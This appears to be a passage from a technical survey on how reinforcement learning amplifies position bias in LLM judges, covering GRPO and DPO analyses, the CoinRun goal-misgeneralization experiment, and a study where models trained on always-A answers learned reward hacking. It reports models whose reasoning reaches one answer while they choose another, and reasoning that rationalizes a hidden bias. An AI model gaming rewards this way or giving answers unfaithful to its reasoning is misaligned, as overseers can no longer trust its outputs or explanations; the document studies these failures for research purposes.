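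Xiao and colleagues then add a KL penalty. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two scores. For two responses, the trained model's odds of preferring the first are then a product:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{trained}} = \text{odds}_{\text{start}} \times \text{odds}_{\text{reward}}$$

The first factor is the starting model's odds, and the second is the reward model's odds after dividing its scores by β. The trained model reproduces human preferences if β is 1 and the starting model has no preference. They use the term preference collapse only for the extreme case in which the starting model gives one response a probability near 0 or 1, so the less likely response has almost no chance whatever people prefer. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's preference between two randomly sampled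 responses was very often close to 0 or 1.

The paper therefore describes two separate ways a judge can reach a lopsided result. The reward can outweigh the penalty, or the starting model can already be lopsided. The second depends less on the skew and applies to the Mistral judge.

The sizes differ because a Bradley–Terry score is not a reward of 0 or 1. For a 55/45 split, the two verdicts' scores differ by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, twice the gap of 0.10 between their average rewards. DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so with the same labels and the same β it shifts the log-odds twice as far as reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. This is why DPO took the judge in the earlier calculation to 88% at β = 0.1, while reinforcement learning takes it to 73%. On this model, a mild skew should do more damage through DPO than through plain reward maximization.

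The remedies also differ. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied outputs, chosen so that the trained model matches the reward model's preferences. This improved their measure of mismatch by 29% to 41%. Matching is the right goal for opinions because the minority's view counts, but a judge that answers A 55% of the time because of a skew in its training data still relies on position, only less visibly than one that always answers A.

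### What GRPO converges to

GRPO differs from the objective above because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation and because its penalty is an estimate of the KL divergence whose gradient differs from that of the divergence. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyzes how these differences affect the stationary policies, which are distributions over answers that further training would leave unchanged. The analysis leaves out clipping, a limit on step size that can also strengthen existing habits, as a later section explains.

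For a question with two possible answers, they derive exact formulas for groups of two rollouts and for very large groups. In a very large group, dividing by the standard deviation σ has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight from β to βσ. As a model concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the reward. They conclude that the reward may largely determine the result when β is 0.04, which was then the default in TRL, a widely used training library.

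Their formulas treat each question separately, with a better answer that the model can learn for that question. A judge that cannot read the responses gives the same p on every pair, so the updates from pairs labelled A and pairs labelled B mostly cancel. What remains is the fraction 2q − 1 of the usual push, which has the same effect as replacing β by β/(2q − 1) in the formulas. From an even start, the predicted shares of A verdicts are:

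| β | Plain reward, exact KL penalty | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% | 85% |
| 0.04 | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

All of these figures exceed 55%, but at β = 0.1 none of them is close to a fixed rule. The exact form of the penalty can matter more than its weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with an exact KL penalty, repeatedly finding the best policy given the success rate of the previous one. If one adapts his recursion to the judge that cannot read, it becomes

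$$\text{logit}\,p_n = \text{logit}\,p_0 + \frac{2q-1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0.1 and an even start, the share of A verdicts goes from 50% to 88%, 96%, 99% and then practically 100%. For any β below about 0.15, the recursion has no resting point short of near-certainty. So two versions of GRPO with the same nominal β of 0.1 and very large groups could end at 85% and at 100%. A report of an experiment on skewed labels needs to state which penalty it used.

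Mroueh's own conclusion is more encouraging. He proves that GRPO raises the probability of success on each prompt above the starting model's. The proof assumes that the model can represent any policy, so it can adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting the others. A judge that could do this would learn the correct verdict for every training pair, either by reading the answers or by memorizing the verdict, and the skew would be irrelevant. An answer's slot helps only when the judge cannot tell pairs labelled A from pairs labelled B.

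### How quickly the preference grows and how slowly it reverses

The formulas so far describe where training ends if it runs long enough. To see how it gets there, leave out the penalty and follow the log-odds z = logit p. On a pair labelled A, the average update to z is proportional to p(1 − p), and on a pair labelled B it has the same size and the opposite sign. Averaged over the dataset, the rate of change is

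$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto (2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

or, if GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the groups are very large,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto (2q-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Both are largest at p = 0.5 and approach zero as the judge becomes certain. Moving from 50% to 99% takes about eight times as long as moving from 50% to 90% under the first, and less than four times as long under the second.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of equation for any number of outcomes:

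$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so common outcomes receive larger updates. But if verdicts A and B earn the same reward on average, both advantages are zero and p stays where it is, apart from sampling noise. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable, with probability ratios growing exponentially even when rewards are equal, is therefore too strong for a judge with two verdicts. If A earns slightly more, the odds of answering A eventually grow roughly in proportion to training time, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. A KL penalty also changes the objective and stops the growth earlier.

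Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. For the judge that cannot read, this turns the average update into q − p, which is the cross-entropy update, and the judge settles at 55%. They tested the idea on tasks with several good answers, but not on judges. On a two-dimensional grid with equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one of them, while the corrected version reached them all.

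In practice, the factor p(1 − p) shows up as groups whose rollouts all agree. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set every advantage in these groups to zero. The table gives the share of groups that agree on a pair when the judge answers A with probability p.

| p | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 52% | 27% | 7% |
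| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

At p = 0.95, about 81% of groups of four contain only A verdicts and so yield no gradient from the reward. In the other groups, Mroueh's analysis implies a large positive or negative advantage for the rare B verdict. In very large groups, this advantage is +4.4 if B is right and −4.4 if B is wrong, while each A verdict gets about 0.2 with the opposite sign. On unreadable pairs with a 55/45 split, the large updates for and against B nearly cancel.

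Dividing by the standard deviation helps less in small groups than the formula for very large groups suggests. With four rollouts, the average update at p = 0.95 is about 20% of its size at p = 0.5, almost the same as the 19% without the division. With a very large group, it would be 44%.

Suppose developers discover the bias at p = 0.95 and continue training on labels that favour B by 55 to 45. Without the division, the average update to the log-odds is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.005. Cross-entropy on the same labels would give 0.5, about a hundred times as much. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result: for each input, the size of the expected gradient is at most proportional to the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, however far the model is from the best answer. The paper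 gives reversing an existing behaviour as a case where this causes trouble, and notes that the supervised gradient need not vanish.

Razin and colleagues found many such inputs in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, and reinforcement learning had little effect on them. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs were not enough to fix this. A short supervised phase worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. For a judge stuck choosing one slot, the natural equivalent is a few supervised steps on pairs shown in both orders before reinforcement learning resumes.

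*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every rollout was wrong. This is weaker evidence that vanishing gradients do harm, because a worse model would fail on more problems even if they did not.

### When the judge can read the responses

A real judge usually gets some information from the content. Suppose it reduces what it reads to a single number s, with higher values favoring A. s is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is d/2 when A is better and −d/2 when B is better. The distance d measures how well the judge can tell the responses apart. A judge that ignores slot and answers A whenever s is positive is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

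By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is better are

$$d \cdot s + \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = d \cdot s + 0.20$$

The judge earns the most reward by answering A whenever this sum is positive. The skew adds a constant 0.20 to the evidence from content, so it changes the verdict only when the content favours B with a probability between 50% and 55%. The table shows how often such near-ties occur. The final column shows the share of pairs on which the judge picks A in both orders of a swap test, assuming that swapping the responses changes only the sign of s.

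| d | Accuracy ignoring slot | Option-A rate of the best rule | Reward gained by using slot | A in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 84% | 1.8 points | 68% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 0.8 points | 30% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% | 0.4 points | 14% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 0.1 points | 5% |

The option-A rates are for evenly split data, while the gain in reward is for the 55/45 training data. If the judge can barely tell which option in a pair is better, the best rule is close to always answering A. At d = 2, the best rule uses slot mainly to break near-ties, and its option-A rate of 52% is below the 55% in the labels. In this model, the best rule amplifies the skew, choosing A more than 55% of the time on evenly split data, only if the judge's accuracy without slot is below about 74%.

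That threshold assumes that all pairs are about equally hard. If a judge reads 70% of its pairs perfectly and the rest not at all, and can tell which are which, its best rule is to answer A on every pair it can't read. On evenly split pairs, it would then choose A 65% of the time and be right 85% of the time. High average accuracy therefore does not rule out amplification. Evaluators should measure the option-A rate separately on the pairs that the judge finds hardest.

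A judge that starts with a strong position bias can be more biased than the best rule for a 55/45 split. In this model, the Mistral judge's very different accuracies in the two slots correspond to d = 1.2 and a constant of about 1.5 in favour of A, which would be optimal if the better response were in slot A 82% of the time. Switching to the best rule for a 55/45 split would reduce how often it picks A from about 85% to 55% and raise its accuracy on the skewed data from 65% to 73%. Most of the available reward comes from relying less on slot, so reinforcement learning on labels that mildly favour A should make this judge less biased towards A, provided that it still samples enough B verdicts to learn from.

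### Where the calculation can mislead

The contrast between matching and maximizing depends on how an evaluator collects verdicts. A judge that learned by cross-entropy to give A a probability of 55% on unreadable pairs will answer A 55% of the time if the evaluator samples its verdicts, but always if the evaluator takes the most likely verdict. When the judge can read the pair, taking the most likely verdict also gives the same answers as maximizing reward, because both follow the same threshold rule. An experiment that compares the two training methods at temperature zero could therefore find identical position bias after both. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling verdicts or recording their probabilities.

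Real training runs also stop long before the optimum, and a judge may learn to rely on position before it learns to compare the responses. If it reaches p = 0.95 on all pairs early on, it answers B on only 5% of rollouts, including for pairs it could have learned to read. When B is the correct answer for such a pair, most small groups agree on the wrong verdict. At the optimum, a judge that reads well would use position only as a mild tie-breaker, but the run might never get there. A mild skew makes this less likely, because it pushes the judge towards A only slowly. In a batch of 64 pairs with q = 0.55, labels for B outnumber labels for A about 18% of the time. The scenario is more plausible if the judge starts with a strong lean.

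Huang and colleagues give some reason to take early concentration seriously. They define a strategy as a group of rollouts that an update strengthens or weakens together. They prove that, under several conditions on learning rate and rollout length, GRPO and two related methods concentrate on one strategy per prompt with high probability. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models on competition mathematics, accuracy rose and later fell abruptly under all five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. Answering by slot could be a strategy in this sense, but their results concern methods of solving problems, and the theorem does not imply that training concentrates on the easiest strategy.

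Developers often filter training prompts by difficulty, which can raise the weight of position, depending on when they filter. Dynamic sampling, which *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes as common in large GRPO systems, discards groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward and draws new ones. The discarded groups contributed nothing to the reward gradient, so the average update grows larger but keeps its direction. Filtering once, before training, is riskier. If developers remove the pairs that the starting judge always gets right, they lose the readable pairs with the better response in slot B. Those pairs would produce errors, and therefore corrections, as soon as the judge began to answer A too often.

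Filtering can also skew an evenly split dataset. Suppose developers start with such a dataset, sample four verdicts per pair from the Mistral judge, and drop every pair on which all four are correct. If each verdict is independent and has the accuracy measured for its slot, this removes 87% of the pairs with the better response in slot A and 0.5% of those with it in slot B. Slot B then holds the better response in 89% of the remaining pairs. Training on them would first reduce the judge's lean towards A and could then make it favour B. Showing every remaining pair in both orders restores the even split.

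## CoinRun and the agent that ran to where the coin usually was

The calculations above matter most for judges that often cannot tell which response is better. In the best-known experiment on position shortcuts in reinforcement learning, however, the goal was plainly visible. An agent trained to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun usually ran past the coin to the place where it had always been during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this result and measures how much contrary evidence it takes to weaken the shortcut. That measurement bears directly on the strong claim, although the learner was a game-playing agent rather than a judge.

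### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles stand between them. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so memorizing one route does not help on new ones.

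*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the agent, an image network, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO builds on. PPO trains a second output, the critic, to predict future reward, and reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the group's average reward.

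Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls this behavior goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. The paper's formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's average probability for agents pursuing various goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its average probability under fixed rules that link observations to actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

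The term fits judges only loosely. Always answering A is a simple fixed rule that hardly needs a goal to explain it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well. A judge that always answers A might meet this condition if it is able to read the pairs, but not if it can't.

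In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined what the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, so the policy had learned to move right. The critic, however, had learned to associate reward with a location, since it predicted the highest reward just before the wall and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

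The agent's coin collection rate is a poor measure of the shortcut, because an agent that runs right collects many coins by accident. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and got stuck less often. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agent collected the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so it may have kept a weak response to the coin.

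### A few randomized levels

To test how stable the shortcut was, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of training levels. The 2021 version of the paper lists shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and the 2022 version extends the range to 20%. The researchers then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

With 2% of the training levels randomized, the agents ran past the coin much less often, and more randomization reduced the failures further. Both versions show the failure rates only as a plot. adamShimi, commenting on a forum post about the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that randomizing 2% of the levels reduced the failures by about a factor of three. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as randomization increased.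 An agent that dies early cannot run past the coin, so this could account for part of the drop.

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels gives the agent contrary evidence in fewer than 2% of them, because running right sometimes still collects the coin. If it does so 59% of the time, as in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the shortcut fails on at most 41% of the randomized levels, or about 0.8% of all training levels. The agent came to rely less on the shortcut even though it worked more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning turns any correlation into a fixed rule, at least when the agent can learn to see the true goal.

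Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind but varied the coin's position differently during training. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. In the test, this agent collected the coin wherever it appeared, even in parts of the level where it had never appeared in training. The agent trained with the coin only at the end went to the end and stayed there until time ran out.

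### Why so few levels were enough

Compare two rules, "go to the coin" and "go right", for agents that are equally good at surviving. On an ordinary level both collect the coin, so the reward does not favour either. If a share α of levels has a random coin, and running right collects it with probability h, the first rule's advantage is

$$\alpha(1-h) = 0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.008$$

This is less than one percentage point of reward, but no ordinary level counteracts it. Once the network has learned to detect the coin, the ordinary levels also reinforce going to it, because the coin is there too.

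The few failures also take up a disproportionate share of training, because an agent that misses the coin and waits at the wall uses all 1,000 steps. If an ordinary level takes 100 steps, failures on 0.8% of levels make up about 8% of the steps PPO learns from. The extra steps also give the agent time to wander back to the coin and be rewarded for it.

A 55/45 split contains far more contrary evidence, since 45% of the pairs contradict the rule "always answer A". The difference is that the other 55% need not be neutral. Suppose a judge that relies on content is right with probability a in either slot. On pairs labelled B, it earns a and the always-A rule earns nothing, while on pairs labelled A it earns a and the always-A rule earns 1. The advantage of relying on content is therefore

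$$0.45\,a - 0.55\,(1-a) = a - 0.55$$

The table gives the two terms in percentage points of reward.

| Case | Contrary examples favour content by | Ordinary examples favour the shortcut by | Net advantage of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 2% randomized | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Judge, 100% accurate | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Judge, 70% accurate | 31.5 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Judge, 56% accurate | 25.2 | 24.2 | 1 |
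| Judge, 50% accurate | 22.5 | 27.5 | −5 |

For a judge that reads perfectly, the incentive to drop the shortcut is more than 50 times as large as in CoinRun. For a judge that reads with 56% accuracy, the incentive is about the same size as in CoinRun, but it is a small difference between two large opposing effects, so noise in the training batches matters much more. At 50% accuracy, training favors the shortcut. This comparison leaves out mixed rules, such as using slot only to break near-ties, which the earlier calculation covers.

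### Where a few contrary examples did not help

The 2% figure does not hold for other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents to control a mouse in three grid mazes. The share of levels that separated the shortcut from the true goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and they also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

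When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, agents given standard training went to the corner until about 10% of the levels contradicted this pattern. The threshold was about the same in a game where agents learned to collect more keys than they needed to open chests. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop agents from relying on the dish. The shortcut fails on most of the levels in these shares, so the comparable figure for CoinRun is nearer 0.8% than 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the coin experiment did not try shares between 0 and 2%, but the 2021 version lists a run at 1%.

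They also prove that such failures are possible in general. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals conflict on a share α of the levels, a policy that always follows the shortcut loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best return can therefore end at this policy whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. A judge that can read perfectly would lose 0.45 by always answering A on a 55/45 split, so training would have to stop very far from the optimum to end at that policy.

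The size of each loss matters as well as its frequency. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because the agent loses little by going to the corner when the cheese is close by.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, a game in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Their training data was enough to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned a reward and shields never did, but preferring shields reduced their reward only slightly in short episodes. These agents collected more shields and fewer apples than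 agents trained on 200-step episodes, though they still collected some apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An agent that follows a shortcut has high regret on the rare levels where the shortcut fails, so those levels appear more often in training. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tested avoided the failure when 1% of levels contradicted the shortcut.

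A judge that can't read the responses and answers A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p on pairs labelled A and p on pairs labelled B. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.5, so minimizing the worst regret would remove the slot preference that reward maximization drives towards 100%. But the method would spend much of its training on unreadable and mislabelled pairs, where regret stays high whatever the judge does. In the game with keys and chests, a poor estimate of regret also made one regret-based method perform worse than standard training.

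### From a coin to a verdict

Some differences between CoinRun and judging make a shortcut more likely to be learned in CoinRun, and others make it more likely in judging. One difference of the first kind is that moving right is part of almost every successful route, so training reinforces it at many steps in each level, even for an agent that heads for the coin. Answering A is a single choice at the end of a rollout and isn't itself part of judging well.

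The coin agent could also unlearn its shortcut more easily than a GRPO-trained judge can, because it ran into many randomly placed coins by accident and its training included a small bonus for varied actions. A judge that answers A in every rollout gets no correction from the 45% of pairs where B is correct, and nothing in the coin experiment corresponds to this.

The coin agent was a small network trained from scratch, with no prior concept of a coin. After training with the coin always at the end, it may not have recognized one elsewhere. jbkjr and Langosco found that the network's response to coins seemed to depend on where they were, although the researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that they had tested it on a slightly different version of the game from the one used in training. A language model used as a judge starts with some ability to compare responses, and its prompt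 states the task, which should make it easier to learn to judge by content. But it may also start with a preference for responses in one position.

Such a preference may last through later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them again on a second object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the new object's other feature. If judges behave the same way, a judge that already relies on slot might learn less about content from skewed labels than an unbiased judge would.

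In these runs, however, the second stage never penalized the old preference, because the mazes contained only the new object. A judge's slot preference similarly goes unpenalized only on evenly split pairs where the judge cannot tell which answer is better.

The coin is also a distinct object on the screen, while the better of two responses may differ from the worse one by a single flawed step in a long argument. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of contrary levels and kept the coin equally visible. An experiment on judges would be more informative if it held the split at 55/45 and varied how hard the pairs are to tell apart.

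## Multiple-choice math with every correct answer at A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) applied the idea behind the coin experiment to language models. They used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on questions whose correct answers were spread over all four letters. Several models ended up answering A more than 90% of the time. Their task was similar to a judge's, since they read a prompt, wrote some reasoning and named one of several labelled slots.

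### Two versions of the same questions

The questions come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numeric answers. For each problem, GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options meant to reflect common procedural mistakes. Filtering left 1,266 questions for training, and the test used a separate 135.

Mishra and colleagues made two training sets with identical questions, options and answers. They shuffled the correct option across the four letters in the control set and always put it at A in the biased set. Every label in the biased set is correct, so an audit that checks labels one at a time would miss the problem, but counting how often each letter is correct would reveal it immediately.

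The experiment used ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and up to three random seeds each. Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the original model. The reward had two parts, one for following the output format and one for choosing the correct letter. It did not depend on how good the reasoning was or whether the letter agreed with it.

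Training had three stages. The models first learned to answer with only a letter, then to add reasoning after the letter, and finally to write the reasoning before the letter. All the main results come from the end of the last stage, the only one in which the reasoning could influence the choice of letter.

### Which models learned the rule

After control training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about 67% accuracy and chose option A 33% of the time. After biased training, it had about 26% accuracy and chose option A 99% of the time. In Llama 3.1-8B, biased training lowered accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the option-A rate from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy and low option-A rates.

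Llama's 31% is close to the highest score possible for a model that chooses A 94% of the time. If A is correct on a quarter of the test, the model can get at most those items right, plus the 6% on which it chose another letter. So it was probably right nearly every time it didn't choose A. This inference is rough because randomly shuffling 135 items can easily put A's share three or four points away from 25%. But it suggests that the model still used the content and needed very strong evidence before choosing anything other than A.

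Size alone does not explain which models resisted, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Skill at the task probably matters, because a model that solves almost every question earns the same reward in almost every rollout, so GRPO has little to reinforce.

During training, Mishra and colleagues also measured how often the models chose option A on a validation set with shuffled answers. In susceptible models this rate rose quickly, though the timing varied between models and seeds. Together with the control runs, this is good evidence that the biased labels caused the preference for A. The researchers did not run a version with every correct answer at D, which would have shown whether the models learn any letter as readily as A.

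### Reasoning-answer decoupling

In one test question, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. The question is how much more C costs than B. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that B costs $9, C costs $11, and the difference is $2. The value 2 was option D, but the model chose option A, which was 3.

Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, meaning that the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option. They measured it with a numeric check, which compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and by using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the average share of test items that each method counted as decoupled.

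| Model | Numeric, control | Numeric, biased | Judge, control | Judge, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

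The two methods agree well on how much decoupling biased training added in Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 28 points by the numeric check and 31 by the judge. They disagree widely on Qwen2.5-3B, where the numeric check gives 19 points and the judge gives 60. The numeric check misses cases in which the model finds the answer and then writes another number, such as the value of option A. The judge may overcount because it is too lenient with weak reasoning. It reported decoupling in 31% of Gemma 3-1B's control answers, where the numeric check found 6%.

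The 66% for Qwen2.5-3B deserves extra caution. The table gives the same standard deviation, 0.020, for every biased and recovered figure in that model's row. One of those figures is an average of 0.000, and because a share can't be negative, it can't average zero and still vary that much. The numeric figure of 19% is safer to quote, although it is probably an undercount.

Decoupling also does not explain all of the lost accuracy. If biased training had changed only Llama 3.1-8B's final letter and left its reasoning at the earlier 82% accuracy, the reasoning would have been right and the letter wrong on roughly 55% of the test, but the judge found this on 29%. Some of the reasoning must have gotten worse or shifted to support A. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same estimate is about 49%, much closer to the judge's 43%.

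A model can keep reasoning correctly while always choosing the same letter because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. The first two stages may also have taught the models to pick a letter without reasoning. A model could then have started the third stage with a letter already chosen and simply written the reasoning before it.

### Reasoning that bends towards A

A model can also learn from its prompt alone that the answer is always A. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that A was correct in each. Accuracy on the question that followed fell by up to 36%. The models wrote reasoning that justified A and did not mention the pattern in the examples.

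Anyone who reads the reasoning in the juice-box case can see that the letter is wrong, but the errors Turpin and colleagues found are harder to spot because the reasoning supports the wrong letter. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found newer models rationalizing an unstated bias even under ordinary prompts. Models trained to think at length before answering still did this, but less often.

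A judge could fail in either way. If it reasons that the second response is better and then picks the first, simply comparing its reasoning with its verdict reveals the failure. But judging leaves far more room for argument than subtracting 9 from 11. A judge that tends to pick slot A can argue for whichever response is there, as in the experiment proposals discussed earlier, and its reasoning would then match its verdict.

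Rewarding only the final answer can make a model's answers stop matching its reasoning, even when nobody has planted a position skew. In tests on questions with images, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) counted correct answers whose reasoning supported a different answer. Before training, these made up 5.9% of multiple-choice answers and 1.8% of open-ended ones, and outcome-only reinforcement learning greatly increased both shares. In the typical multiple-choice failure, the model reasoned its way to one option and then gave the letter of another. *CLARity* (2025) calls this error a dissociated answer.

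*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that plain GRPO raised accuracy but made the model's answers less consistent with its reasoning. The paper's method shuffles the options, has the model answer again from its earlier reasoning, and gives more reward when the two answers agree and are correct. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with plain GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points higher on maths questions.

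Decoupling alone is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a position rule. The evidence is stronger in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues because the numeric check found almost no decoupling in most of the control runs.

### Transfer to other questions

Mishra and colleagues then gave the trained models 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. They took ten each from high-school biology, high-school chemistry, college computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of the questions after biased training, depending on the seed, and on 24–32% after control training. One seed of Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%. With 50 questions, each rate has a standard error of about six or seven points, so differences this large are not sampling noise, although their exact size is uncertain.

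Another test used a single question, a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Each model answered 50 times with the harmful option at A and 50 times with it at B. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was at A and never when it was at B. The original model and the control model each chose it 4% of the time at A and never at B.

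This is a swap test with two slots, the closest thing in the study to pairwise judging. The model followed the slot in most of its answers, although the content overwhelmingly favours one option. Going from 4% to 84% multiplies the odds of choosing the harmful option at A by more than 100, but the lower figure rests on two answers out of 50. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate at A rose only from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near zero. The wording was the same in both placements, so the change is an effect of the letter and isn't evidence of the model's preferences about killing.

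Models can also learn letter preferences from training data that nobody meant to skew. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions cut down to two options, then tested them on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J. Both models chose A and B too often. When trained on ten-option questions instead, they spread their choices more evenly than the original models did. The letters C to J are never correct in two-option training, so this correlation is also perfect, though it comes from the question format.

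A judge that learns a slot preference on one kind of comparison may therefore show it on others. A developer who trains a judge on skewed maths pairs would have to run swap tests on essays and code as well as maths.

### Recovery on shuffled answers

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the rule could be undone by training the biased models for another 200 GRPO steps on the control set. Some returned almost to the level of the control models. In Qwen2.5-3B, decoupling fell to zero by the numeric check and to 0.7% by the judge. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell only from 28.6% to 17.8% by the numeric check, with large differences between seeds.

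Recovery was worse on questions unlike the training data. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B seeds still chose A on roughly 84% of the MMLU questions, compared with 72–80% before recovery. Two seeds of Llama 3.2-3B still chose A on 76% and 72% of them. On the harmful-choice question, Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked the harmful option 70% of the time when it was at A.

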